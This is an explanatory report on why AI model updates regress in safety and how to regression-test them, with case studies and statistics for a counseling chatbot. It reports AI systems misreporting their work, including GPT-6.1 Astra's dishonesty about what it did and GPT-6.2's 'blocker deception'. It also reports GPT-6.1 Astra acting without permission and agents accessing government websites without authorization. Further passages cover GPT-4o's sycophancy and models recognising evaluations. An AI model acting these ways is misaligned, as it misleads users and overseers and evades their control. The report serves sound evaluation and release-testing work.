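Santos de Moura and colleagues traced one regression to a more sophisticated way of solving the task. Some tasks required a program that searches a text for whatever its user types. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain search, while the newest ones treated the user's input as a regular expression, a notation for describing patterns in text. This is more flexible, but it lets an attacker supply a pattern and a text that take the computer an extremely long time to compare.

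Other regressions lasted only one generation. The middle Qwen flagship, a model specialized for programming, was clearly the least secure in its family on six of the 16 weakness types, but its successor recovered on all six.

The study recommends that providers compare versions separately for each type of weakness and that developers repeat their security checks after every model change. The counseling service could likewise score its test conversations separately for teenagers, visitors with eating disorders and visitors who mention suicide. Otherwise, a better overall score might hide a worse one for the visitors most at risk.

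### Changes under a single name

All of these studies compared models with different names. Even the two GPT-4 snapshots had separate identifiers, so a developer could stay on the March version until OpenAI withdrew it. None measured what happens when a provider changes the weights or the serving stack but keeps the name, so they don't show how often providers do this or how much it affects safety.

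Updates within a model generation can change safety behavior substantially, even though they usually involve much less retraining than a new generation does. In three months, GPT-4 went from answering nearly all the poll questions to declining most of them. A rewritten system prompt or a stricter classifier could also change many refusals at once.

Facchini's repeated tests of one GPT-4.1 snapshot and the 30 days of probes in the ICML paper come closer to the question, but neither could identify the cause of the differences they found. Silent updates are also harder to study than changes between named versions. Chen and colleagues could test the March and June models side by side because OpenAI still offered both. After a silent update, the old version is usually unavailable, so researchers can compare the two only if someone recorded the old one's answers beforehand.

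## Why did providers' own checks miss harmful updates?

Outsiders who notice that a model's answers have changed rarely learn why. The provider can investigate, because it has both versions and a record of what it did in between. A few providers have published their investigations after an update went wrong. These accounts call for some caution because they come from the companies at fault, but they describe release checks in more detail than outsiders could.

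### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. Each involved new post-training. OpenAI says it often tests many small training adjustments separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for release.

OpenAI intended its April 2025 update to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One adjustment added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor replies that agree with them. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's early assessment was that each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened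 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two adjustments to a model's training can each pass a test alone but teach the model to flatter when combined, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 10 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. Suppose two adjustments each raise approval's share by 15 percentage points. With either one alone, the honest reply still scores higher, by 7.25 to 6.75. With both, approval makes up 40 percent of the total, and the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, so training would favor flattery.

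The combined model then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it examined | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on collections of prompts covering math, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent time talking with it | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
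| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, but also answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who received the new model | Users seemed to like it |

None of these reviews specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but the release process did not yet include their work. OpenAI had not explicitly told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

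The safety evaluations mostly assumed a user with bad intentions, so they could easily miss harmful replies to users who weren't attacking the model. For example, a despairing visitor might want a counseling chatbot to agree that nothing will ever help, and the chatbot might do so.

OpenAI released the update despite a few testers' unease because its scores and A/B test results were good, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The A/B test deserved less weight than it got because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the model had become more helpful.

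The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Ubuntu checks for regressions while it phases in an update, but the only such monitoring OpenAI's account describes took place after the rollout had finished.

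Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version. OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable, so changing the prompt first made sense as a stopgap, although Ubuntu's rule is to revert first. Neither step could help users who had already acted on the model's advice.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

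In its account of May 2, 2025, OpenAI committed to several changes:

- Faults in a model's behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can block a release. Testers' judgment can be enough evidence, even if the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer for an "alpha" phase, much like the people who choose to use Ubuntu's -proposed channel.
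- OpenAI announces even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explains their known limitations.

The commitment on deception changed how OpenAI used its tests. The company already tested for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but had used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. It also said it would revise how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, because it had focused too much on their immediate reactions.

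Later documents show that the tests expanded. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presented new benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health, and compared an update to ChatGPT's default model with an August version. More than 170 mental health experts had worked on the update, which OpenAI said reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which accompanied an update to two existing models, had sections on mental health conversations, deceiving users and obeying restrictions. In April 2025, OpenAI could release an incremental update to every ChatGPT user without publishing a report on any of these subjects.

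### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, runs a Claude model as an agent that reads and edits code, runs programs and decides what to do next. In March and April 2026 users complained that it was getting worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and a kit for building agents, but a deployer who called the same models directly through the API would have noticed no difference.

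| Change | Purpose | In effect (2026) | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits | March 4 to April 7 | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Cheaper and faster resumption | March 26 to April 10 | The tool became forgetful and repetitive |
| Limits on reply length in the system prompt | Less wordy replies | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

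Anthropic's tests had detected the drawback of the first of these, but the company misjudged what its users would prefer. Reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks before it acts. In the tests, medium effort scored slightly lower on intelligence but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic decided the trade-off was worthwhile and told users about it in a message inside the product. When users complained, it made the setting easier to find, but most stayed with the default.

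The deletion of old reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use its reasons for earlier edits. It also temporarily stores a copy of the conversation, which makes each new request cheaper. After an hour without activity, that copy had expired and resuming was expensive anyway, so Anthropic intended to delete the old reasoning once, at that point, to reduce the text to be processed.

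Instead, the deletion continued for the rest of the session. Each request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly, because each deletion made the stored copy useless.

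This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which a quick test would never create. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One, which ran only on internal servers, changed how messages were queued. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the version that customers had. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

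Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The company has since begun giving the reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

The length limits arrived with Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks, and the evaluations it chose showed no regression. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the line. This was within four days of the release, so the broader tests were evidently practical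 to run, but Anthropic had not run them beforehand.

Two of the changes overlapped for almost two weeks, and each affected different users on a different schedule, so users seemed to be complaining of a vague, general decline. Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. It says users made the repairs possible by sending in specific, reproducible examples.

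These failures affected quality, not safety, but similar changes could also alter safety behavior. A 100-word limit would leave the counseling chatbot less room to both ask about self-harm and give a crisis number. If old reasoning disappeared, the model would still have the visitor's words but might lose its earlier conclusion that the visitor was at risk. Quality problems are also easier for users to notice. A programmer can see that code doesn't run, but a visitor who gets breathing exercises cannot know that last week's chatbot would have offered a crisis line.

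Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised soak periods, more evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence. Linux distributions have used the same methods for years, but Debian makes ordinary uploads wait whether or not anyone expects them to cause damage. Anthropic's rule depends on someone recognizing the risk in advance. Staff knew that lowering reasoning effort had a downside, but they expected deleting old reasoning to affect only cost and speed, so the new rule might not have delayed that change.

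### Faulty servers at Anthropic and two failures at xAI

Anthropic had dealt with a similar tangle seven months earlier, this time in the machinery that runs its models. InfoQ (2025) summarizes three overlapping faults from the company's investigation:

- A routing error connected with the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31, 2025.
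- Misconfigured servers corrupted some replies from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It disturbed the step that picks out the likeliest next words.

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and each fault had different symptoms on different hardware and affected a different share of requests, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Pinning a snapshot did not protect deployers from these faults. As late as September 12, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to its list of affected models. Willison (2025), who had earlier criticized OpenAI for undocumented changes, welcomed the amount of detail Anthropic gave and quoted its assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand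 or server load.

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, someone bypassed the review process for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok answers posts on the social network X, and in May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, an unauthorized change to the prompt on May 14 had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

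xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok was posting antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions. These made Grok easily influenced by the posts it was reading, including extremist ones. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

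xAI stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in the apology reproduced by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If so, testing the model alone would not have found it. The repairs promised in May probably did little to prevent it either, since they mostly controlled who could edit the prompt, and the old instructions came in through a code update. xAI thanked users of X for reporting the abuse. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it learned a good deal about its own update from the people who had received it.

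### A check that held

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

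Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the model before it on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorized, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. According to the Journal, quoted by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, the model would go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

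The same model had improved in another way, as it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding such laziness and staying within scope. This update might have raised a single score for completed tasks, since an agent that never stops to ask permission can finish more of them.

OpenAI had a better chance of catching this regression than it had with GPT-4o. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, already had sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, so the company had tests for both properties and an earlier model to compare with. In May 2025, it had also promised to treat deception, among other faults, as a reason to block a release. In the GPT-4o case, the only warning was a feeling among some testers, which is harder to defend than a worse test result when other results are good.

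The timing leaves some doubt about how much credit the process deserves, since the same test results might have led to a different decision at another time. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. The company had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day.

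Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but objected to a private company making it. Debian's release team also decides for itself what to ship, but its published hints let outsiders see when it makes an exception.

OpenAI made its next such decision seven weeks later, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this fault, which it calls "blocker deception". OpenAI had also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak and had adjusted what the model refused, but Mowshowitz thought this solved only part of the problem.

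Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, so a regression there does not automatically block an OpenAI model. By default, britney would have blocked the update, but OpenAI seems to judge how serious each regression is. This allows sensible exceptions, but also the kind of reasoning that led to the release of the GPT-4o update. The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in use.

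### Five causes

The failures have five causes between them, and distributions have a practice that addresses most of them.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Distribution practice |
|---|---|---|
| No test for the property | GPT-4o's sycophancy | Running the tests of dependent packages |
| A metric that rewarded the harm | User approval in GPT-4o's training and A/B test | None |
| Interaction between changes | GPT-4o's training adjustments; Claude Code's prompt edits | Small updates; tests that isolate one upload |
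| A tested build unlike the public one | Claude Code's internal version | Testing the exact package that users will get |
| A change outside the release process | Grok's system prompt in May 2025 | One route for all changes, with public overrides |

A missing test is the hardest gap to rule out, because nobody can list in advance every property that needs testing. Running other people's tests reduces the problem, as it does in Debian. A few of the psychologist's conversations might have exposed a model that agreed with everything a despairing visitor said. But a fault that nobody thought to test for would still get through, as happened with Debian's predictable OpenSSL keys, which went undetected for almost twenty months.

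Software distributions have no remedy for a metric that rewards harm, because nobody trains a package to win users' approval, and a program doesn't adapt to its tests even when they are poor. An AI provider would need at least one measure that played no part in training the model, and would have to let a bad result on it outweigh good results elsewhere. OpenAI's expert testers provided such a measure in April 2025, but the company overruled them.

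Debian's Britney software tests uploads in isolation, so Debian can often tell which one caused a fault. Anthropic could similarly look for the cause of a fault in its system prompt by removing lines and rerunning the tests. But once OpenAI had trained a single model with all its adjustments, it could not remove only the thumbs-up signal without retraining the model. Testing the adjustments separately had not revealed the problem either, so the combined model needed its own test for sycophancy.

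Ubuntu's rule that testers use the exact build from -proposed would have ruled out testing on a special internal copy of Claude Code. It might not have exposed the deletion bug, which stayed hidden in most command-line sessions even on the public version. The test plan would also have needed a step in which someone left a session idle for over an hour and then continued it. To catch faults like those of August 2025, Anthropic would need to test on each kind of chip it uses, as Debian does with processors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes internal deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring, as a stage before external deployment. This stage resembles an early release channel, but staff can find customers' problems there only if they use what customers will get.

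Grok's prompt change would have been hard to make in a Linux distribution, where even a one-line change has to enter the archive as a new package version. Providers could likewise require every prompt, router setting and piece of server code to pass the same checks as new weights before it goes into use. That would stop an employee who ignores the review process, but not someone with the authority to approve a release, such as the attacker who published the backdoored version of xz.

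## How can behavior that varies from run to run be regression-tested?

Running every change through the same checks helps only if the checks distinguish a worse model from a chance failure. Debian can treat a flaky test as faulty, but intermittent failure is normal for a language model.

Suppose the counseling chatbot responds correctly to a certain hint at self-harm 80 percent of the time, on both the old model and the new one. If the psychologist runs the conversation once on each, the old model will pass and the new one will fail 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2). This counts as a negative flip, although the success rate hasn't changed. Another 16 percent of comparisons will show a false improvement. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one gets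 wrong. In this example, single runs would put that rate at 20 percent (16/80).

More reliable models reduce the problem but don't remove it. If both versions pass each of 300 conversations 99 percent of the time, there is still a 95 percent chance that running each version once will produce at least one negative flip by chance. A rule that blocked an update over a single such flip would block nearly all updates. Single runs can also miss real regressions. If the pass rate on a conversation falls from 90 to 50 percent, one run of each version shows a negative flip only 45 percent of the time.

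Testers can set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time, but some variation remains. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch can affect how the arithmetic rounds, occasionally enough to change a reply. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reran 55 cases that had appeared to flip in an earlier experiment. On vLLM, a program for running models, 22 of them flipped again, but none did with arithmetic designed to give the same result in any batch. Because the rerun covered only cases that were already suspect, it doesn't show how often replies flip in general. A temperature of zero also hides how often visitors will get a bad reply at the settings the chatbot really uses, which is what the psychologist most needs to know.

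### Why the prompt belongs in the test

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), Ma, Yang and Kästner argued for regression testing of hosted models. They asked five versions of GPT-3.5 to label online comments and GitHub discussions as toxic or not, using four differently worded prompts, and treated each pair of versions as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 59 percent of the combinations of prompt and update. Across all combinations, 10.9 percent of labels went from right to wrong. Random variation between runs cannot explain most of these regressions, because in 64 percent of them the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs.

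The same update could improve accuracy with one prompt and reduce it with another. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots, accuracy on the online comments fell from 77 to 67 percent with a short instruction, but rose from 73 to 77 percent when the instruction came with two examples. Developers who used the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo" received that update automatically. Because test results depend on both the model and the prompt, the counseling service has to run its regression tests with its own system prompt and record the prompt's version.

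Ma and colleagues concluded that single cases change result too often to serve as tests, while an average over all cases hides too much. They recommended testing groups of similar cases and setting a limit for each group. For example, toxic discussions made up 42.5 percent of their GitHub collection but 90 percent of the regressions.

### Fifty runs of each question

With enough runs, a tester can still judge individual cases. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared models across three upgrades, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Between July 30 and August 13, 2026, they asked each model 900 questions 50 times each, collecting 135,000 responses in total. The questions came from public benchmarks, with 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics and 300 on following exact instructions. For each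 question, only the model's name changed between requests.

Suppose the old model answered one of the knowledge questions correctly 40 times out of 50, and the new model 25 times out of 50. Xu and Wu used Fisher's exact test to find how likely chance is to produce such a gap. The two models gave 65 correct answers in 100 responses. If those responses were split at random into two groups of 50, the groups would differ by 15 or more correct answers only about 0.3 percent of the time, a figure called the p-value.

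A small p-value is weaker evidence of a change when hundreds of questions are tested. If nothing had changed, a cutoff of 5 percent could still flag about 25 of the 500 by chance. Xu and Wu therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions, at 5 percent. Their method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own cutoff. With 500 questions, the cutoffs are 0.01 percent for the smallest p-value, 0.02 percent for the next and so on up to 5 percent. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is at or below its cutoff, then flags that question and every question ranked before it. The example's p-value of 0.3 percent would be small enough to be flagged if at least 31 questions had p-values that low.

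A real difference may also be too small to matter, so Xu and Wu required the pass rate to change by at least 20 percentage points. The drop from 80 to 50 percent in the example meets this threshold. They called questions that met both conditions reliably improved or reliably regressed. If the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 20 points of zero, they called the versions practically equivalent on that question. They classed the remaining questions as inconclusive.

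Finally, they used a permutation test to check how often the whole procedure would find changes by chance. They pooled each question's 100 responses, then randomly assigned the labels "old" and "new" and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. For every upgrade and benchmark, at least 95 percent of these shuffles produced no reliable changes, whereas the real labels produced many.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
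|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

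All nine comparisons contain both reliable gains and reliable losses. The score rose in six of them, even though between 4.4 and 8.3 percent of the questions in each reliably got worse. The highest rate was for instructions between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, where 25 of the 300 questions reliably got worse while the score rose by 1.9 points.

The size of a measured loss can depend on the scoring method. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the instruction score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by 0.04 points when the scorer ignored surface formatting. This decline matters mainly to software that reads the replies, as GPT-4's formatting changes did in 2023.

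Xu and Wu also simulated a single run by drawing one response per question from each model. Of the 202 reliable regressions across the nine comparisons, 87 appeared as negative flips, 105 as no change and 10 as improvements. Another 88 negative flips appeared on questions that had not reliably regressed.

Xu and Wu cite an earlier experiment on much smaller models. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 questions, running each ten times and adapting a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed. A single run at temperature zero missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, or about 42 percent. That figure is approximate because the paper gives two different totals for Llama's changed questions. The single run also marked 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed. Cacioli's abstract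 describes those 83 as 25 percent of the unchanged questions, and Xu and Wu repeat this, but they are 25 percent of the flagged questions and only about 5 percent of the unchanged ones.

Neither experiment tested safety, and only 10 of Xu and Wu's 135,000 responses were refusals. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' answers varied, so the share of answers that change might be smaller in a typical product. They also queried the three models one after another over two weeks, so any change to OpenAI's serving stack during that time would have looked like a difference between models.

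### How many responses rare harm requires

Fifty runs are too few to reliably catch a failure that is rare in every conversation. If the chatbot mishandles a hint at self-harm 1 percent of the time, 60 percent of 50-run tests will show no failures. The psychologist has to pool similar conversations and compare failure rates for the whole group.

A standard approximation gives the number of responses needed from each version:

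n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm in either direction at 5 percent when the versions are equally safe. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80 percent. For rates of 1 and 2 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 responses per version.

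| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Responses needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The failure rate doubles in each row, but the rarer the failure, the more responses it takes to see the doubling.

Passing every run also doesn't rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, 300 independent runs would still all pass about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 passes show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 percent. If 5,000 visitors a year hint at self-harm while using a service, a 1 percent failure rate means it fails about 50 of them.

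Running each of the psychologist's 300 conversations eight times produces 2,400 responses, which is enough to compare two models on those conversations but doesn't show how often either model would fail in other conversations. To measure that, it is better to add new conversations than to repeat the same ones more times.

A provider can measure much rarer failures than a deployer can. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that estimates harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Researchers sample from an unsafe copy of the model, made to produce harmful replies far more often. They weight each reply by how likely the real model is to write it compared with the copy, so a harmful reply that the copy is 100 times as likely to write counts as one hundredth of a failure. The counseling service could not do this because it cannot modify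 its provider's model.

### Stopping a test early

Many tests have a clear result long before they reach their planned size. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets a tester stop at that point without increasing the risk of error.

Suppose the service considers a 1 percent failure rate acceptable and a 2 percent rate unacceptable. After each run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at a 2 percent failure rate by their probability at a 1 percent rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, and each pass lowers it by about 1 percent (0.98 / 0.99). The tester rejects the model if the ratio reaches 16 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 0.21. These limits come from allowing a 5 percent risk of rejecting an acceptable model and a 20 percent risk of accepting an unacceptable one (0.8 / 0.05 and 0.2 /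 0.95).

With no failures, the test ends after 154 responses. Five failures in the first 70 responses would end it with a rejection. If the true rate is 1 or 2 percent, the test takes roughly 400 to 550 responses on average, compared with about 790 for a fixed-size test with the same risks. If the rate is between the two, the test takes longer. These figures are far below 2,300, mainly because the tester compares the new model with a fixed limit and doesn't also have to measure the old model. The tester must set the limits in advance. A tester who repeated an ordinary significance test after every response, and stopped at the first significant result, would raise far more false alarms than the nominal 5 percent.

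*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts Wald's test for AI agents and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the evidence doesn't yet justify a pass or a fail. Bhardwaj calculates that a fixed-size test needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a 10-point drop. A suite of 50 scenarios would then take 5,000 runs per update, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent task. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78 percent. But those runs cost only about 3 cents each, so the result is weaker evidence about the long, expensive tasks for which savings matter most.

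Testers can also save runs by using the results so far to choose which prompt to run next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, update an estimate of every prompt's pass rate after each response, then run the prompt expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43 to 44 percent fewer runs than going through the prompts in turn. It saved nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, when the goal was to count the requests that GPT-4o mini refused more than 95 percent of the time. The model refused nearly all of them reliably, and confirming a rate that high takes many runs of each request. With a threshold of 80 percent or lower, the method saved 54 to 84 percent of runs, but a crisis service would probably want the stricter threshold.

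A high average refusal rate can hide a request that the model almost never refuses. In the same experiment, GPT-4o mini refused most of the requests almost every time, but Kher and colleagues calculated a 90 percent probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2 percent of the time. Someone who found such a request could get a harmful answer on nearly every attempt.

### Writing requirements and setting limits

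Before any of these calculations, someone has to decide which failures count and how many are acceptable. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), by Chishti, Oyinloye and Li of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, proposes that deployers record these decisions in a production contract, a list of rules for the model's behavior with a measurable limit for each. A test suite then groups prompts by risk, and a compatibility gate compares each group's results with its limit and holds the update for review if any group falls short. In the paper's example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95 percent of its database tests, follow the required output format every time and commit no security violations.

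They tried the idea on a very small scale, running 25 programming prompts three to five times each on Claude models, by hand, through the web interface. Code for logins and databases stayed mostly stable from model to model, while structured output changed more. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one of them the next day. They took this as a possible sign of an unannounced infrastructure change, but with so few runs it could easily have been chance.

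Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition. A limit of zero violations also means little without a number of runs, because five runs with no violation are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 45 percent. A contract should therefore state how many responses the tester must collect for each limit.

Part of a contract for the counseling service might look like this. The limits are invented, and the psychologist would have to weigh how much harm each failure could cause.

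| Risk category | Requirement | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hints at self-harm | Ask about it directly and give the crisis number | 1% |
| Eating disorders | Give no calorie targets or weight-loss advice | 1% |
| Ordinary complaints | Respond to the problem, without refusing or giving the crisis number | 5% |
| Questions about medication | Recommend no dose and refer the visitor to a clinician | 2% |
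| Signal to staff | Include the exact line that the service's software looks for | 0.5% |

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives a broader starting list of risks: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Out-of-scope advice is easy to overlook because it may be correct. For example, a chatbot might name the right dose of an antidepressant even though its operators did not intend it to give dosing advice and may not be allowed to offer it.

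The row for ordinary complaints guards against a model that passes the self-harm tests by treating everyone as suicidal. Paired cases reveal this problem. For example, the suite might pair "I can't face another day with my boss" with "I can't face another day" and count a pass only if the model handles both correctly. Scoring the pairs this way also makes it harder to mistake a general increase in caution for better judgment.

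Some visitors only gradually reveal that they are in danger, so the suite needs conversations with several turns. Two models will reply differently to the first message, and after that the conversations are no longer comparable. The psychologist can instead fix the conversation up to a certain message and have both models write only the next reply. This comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether a model would have discouraged the visitor from saying more. To test that, a person or another model has to play the visitor through a whole conversation.

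Past failures belong in the test suite permanently, as in ordinary software testing. Tessa's calorie advice would be an obvious first entry for any service that talks with people who have eating disorders. The psychologist should add several variations of the prompt behind each failure, because a model may handle the original wording well and still fail when a visitor puts it differently.

### Checking the grader

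Few services can pay a psychologist to read thousands of replies for every update, so they will usually have another language model grade them. The grader's mistakes can outnumber the real failures. Suppose 1 percent of 2,300 replies are unsafe, and the grader catches all 23 but wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe ones. That adds about 46 false alarms, twice the number of real failures. A psychologist can read all the flagged replies and discard the false alarms, but should also read a random sample of the others, because the grader may have missed some failures.

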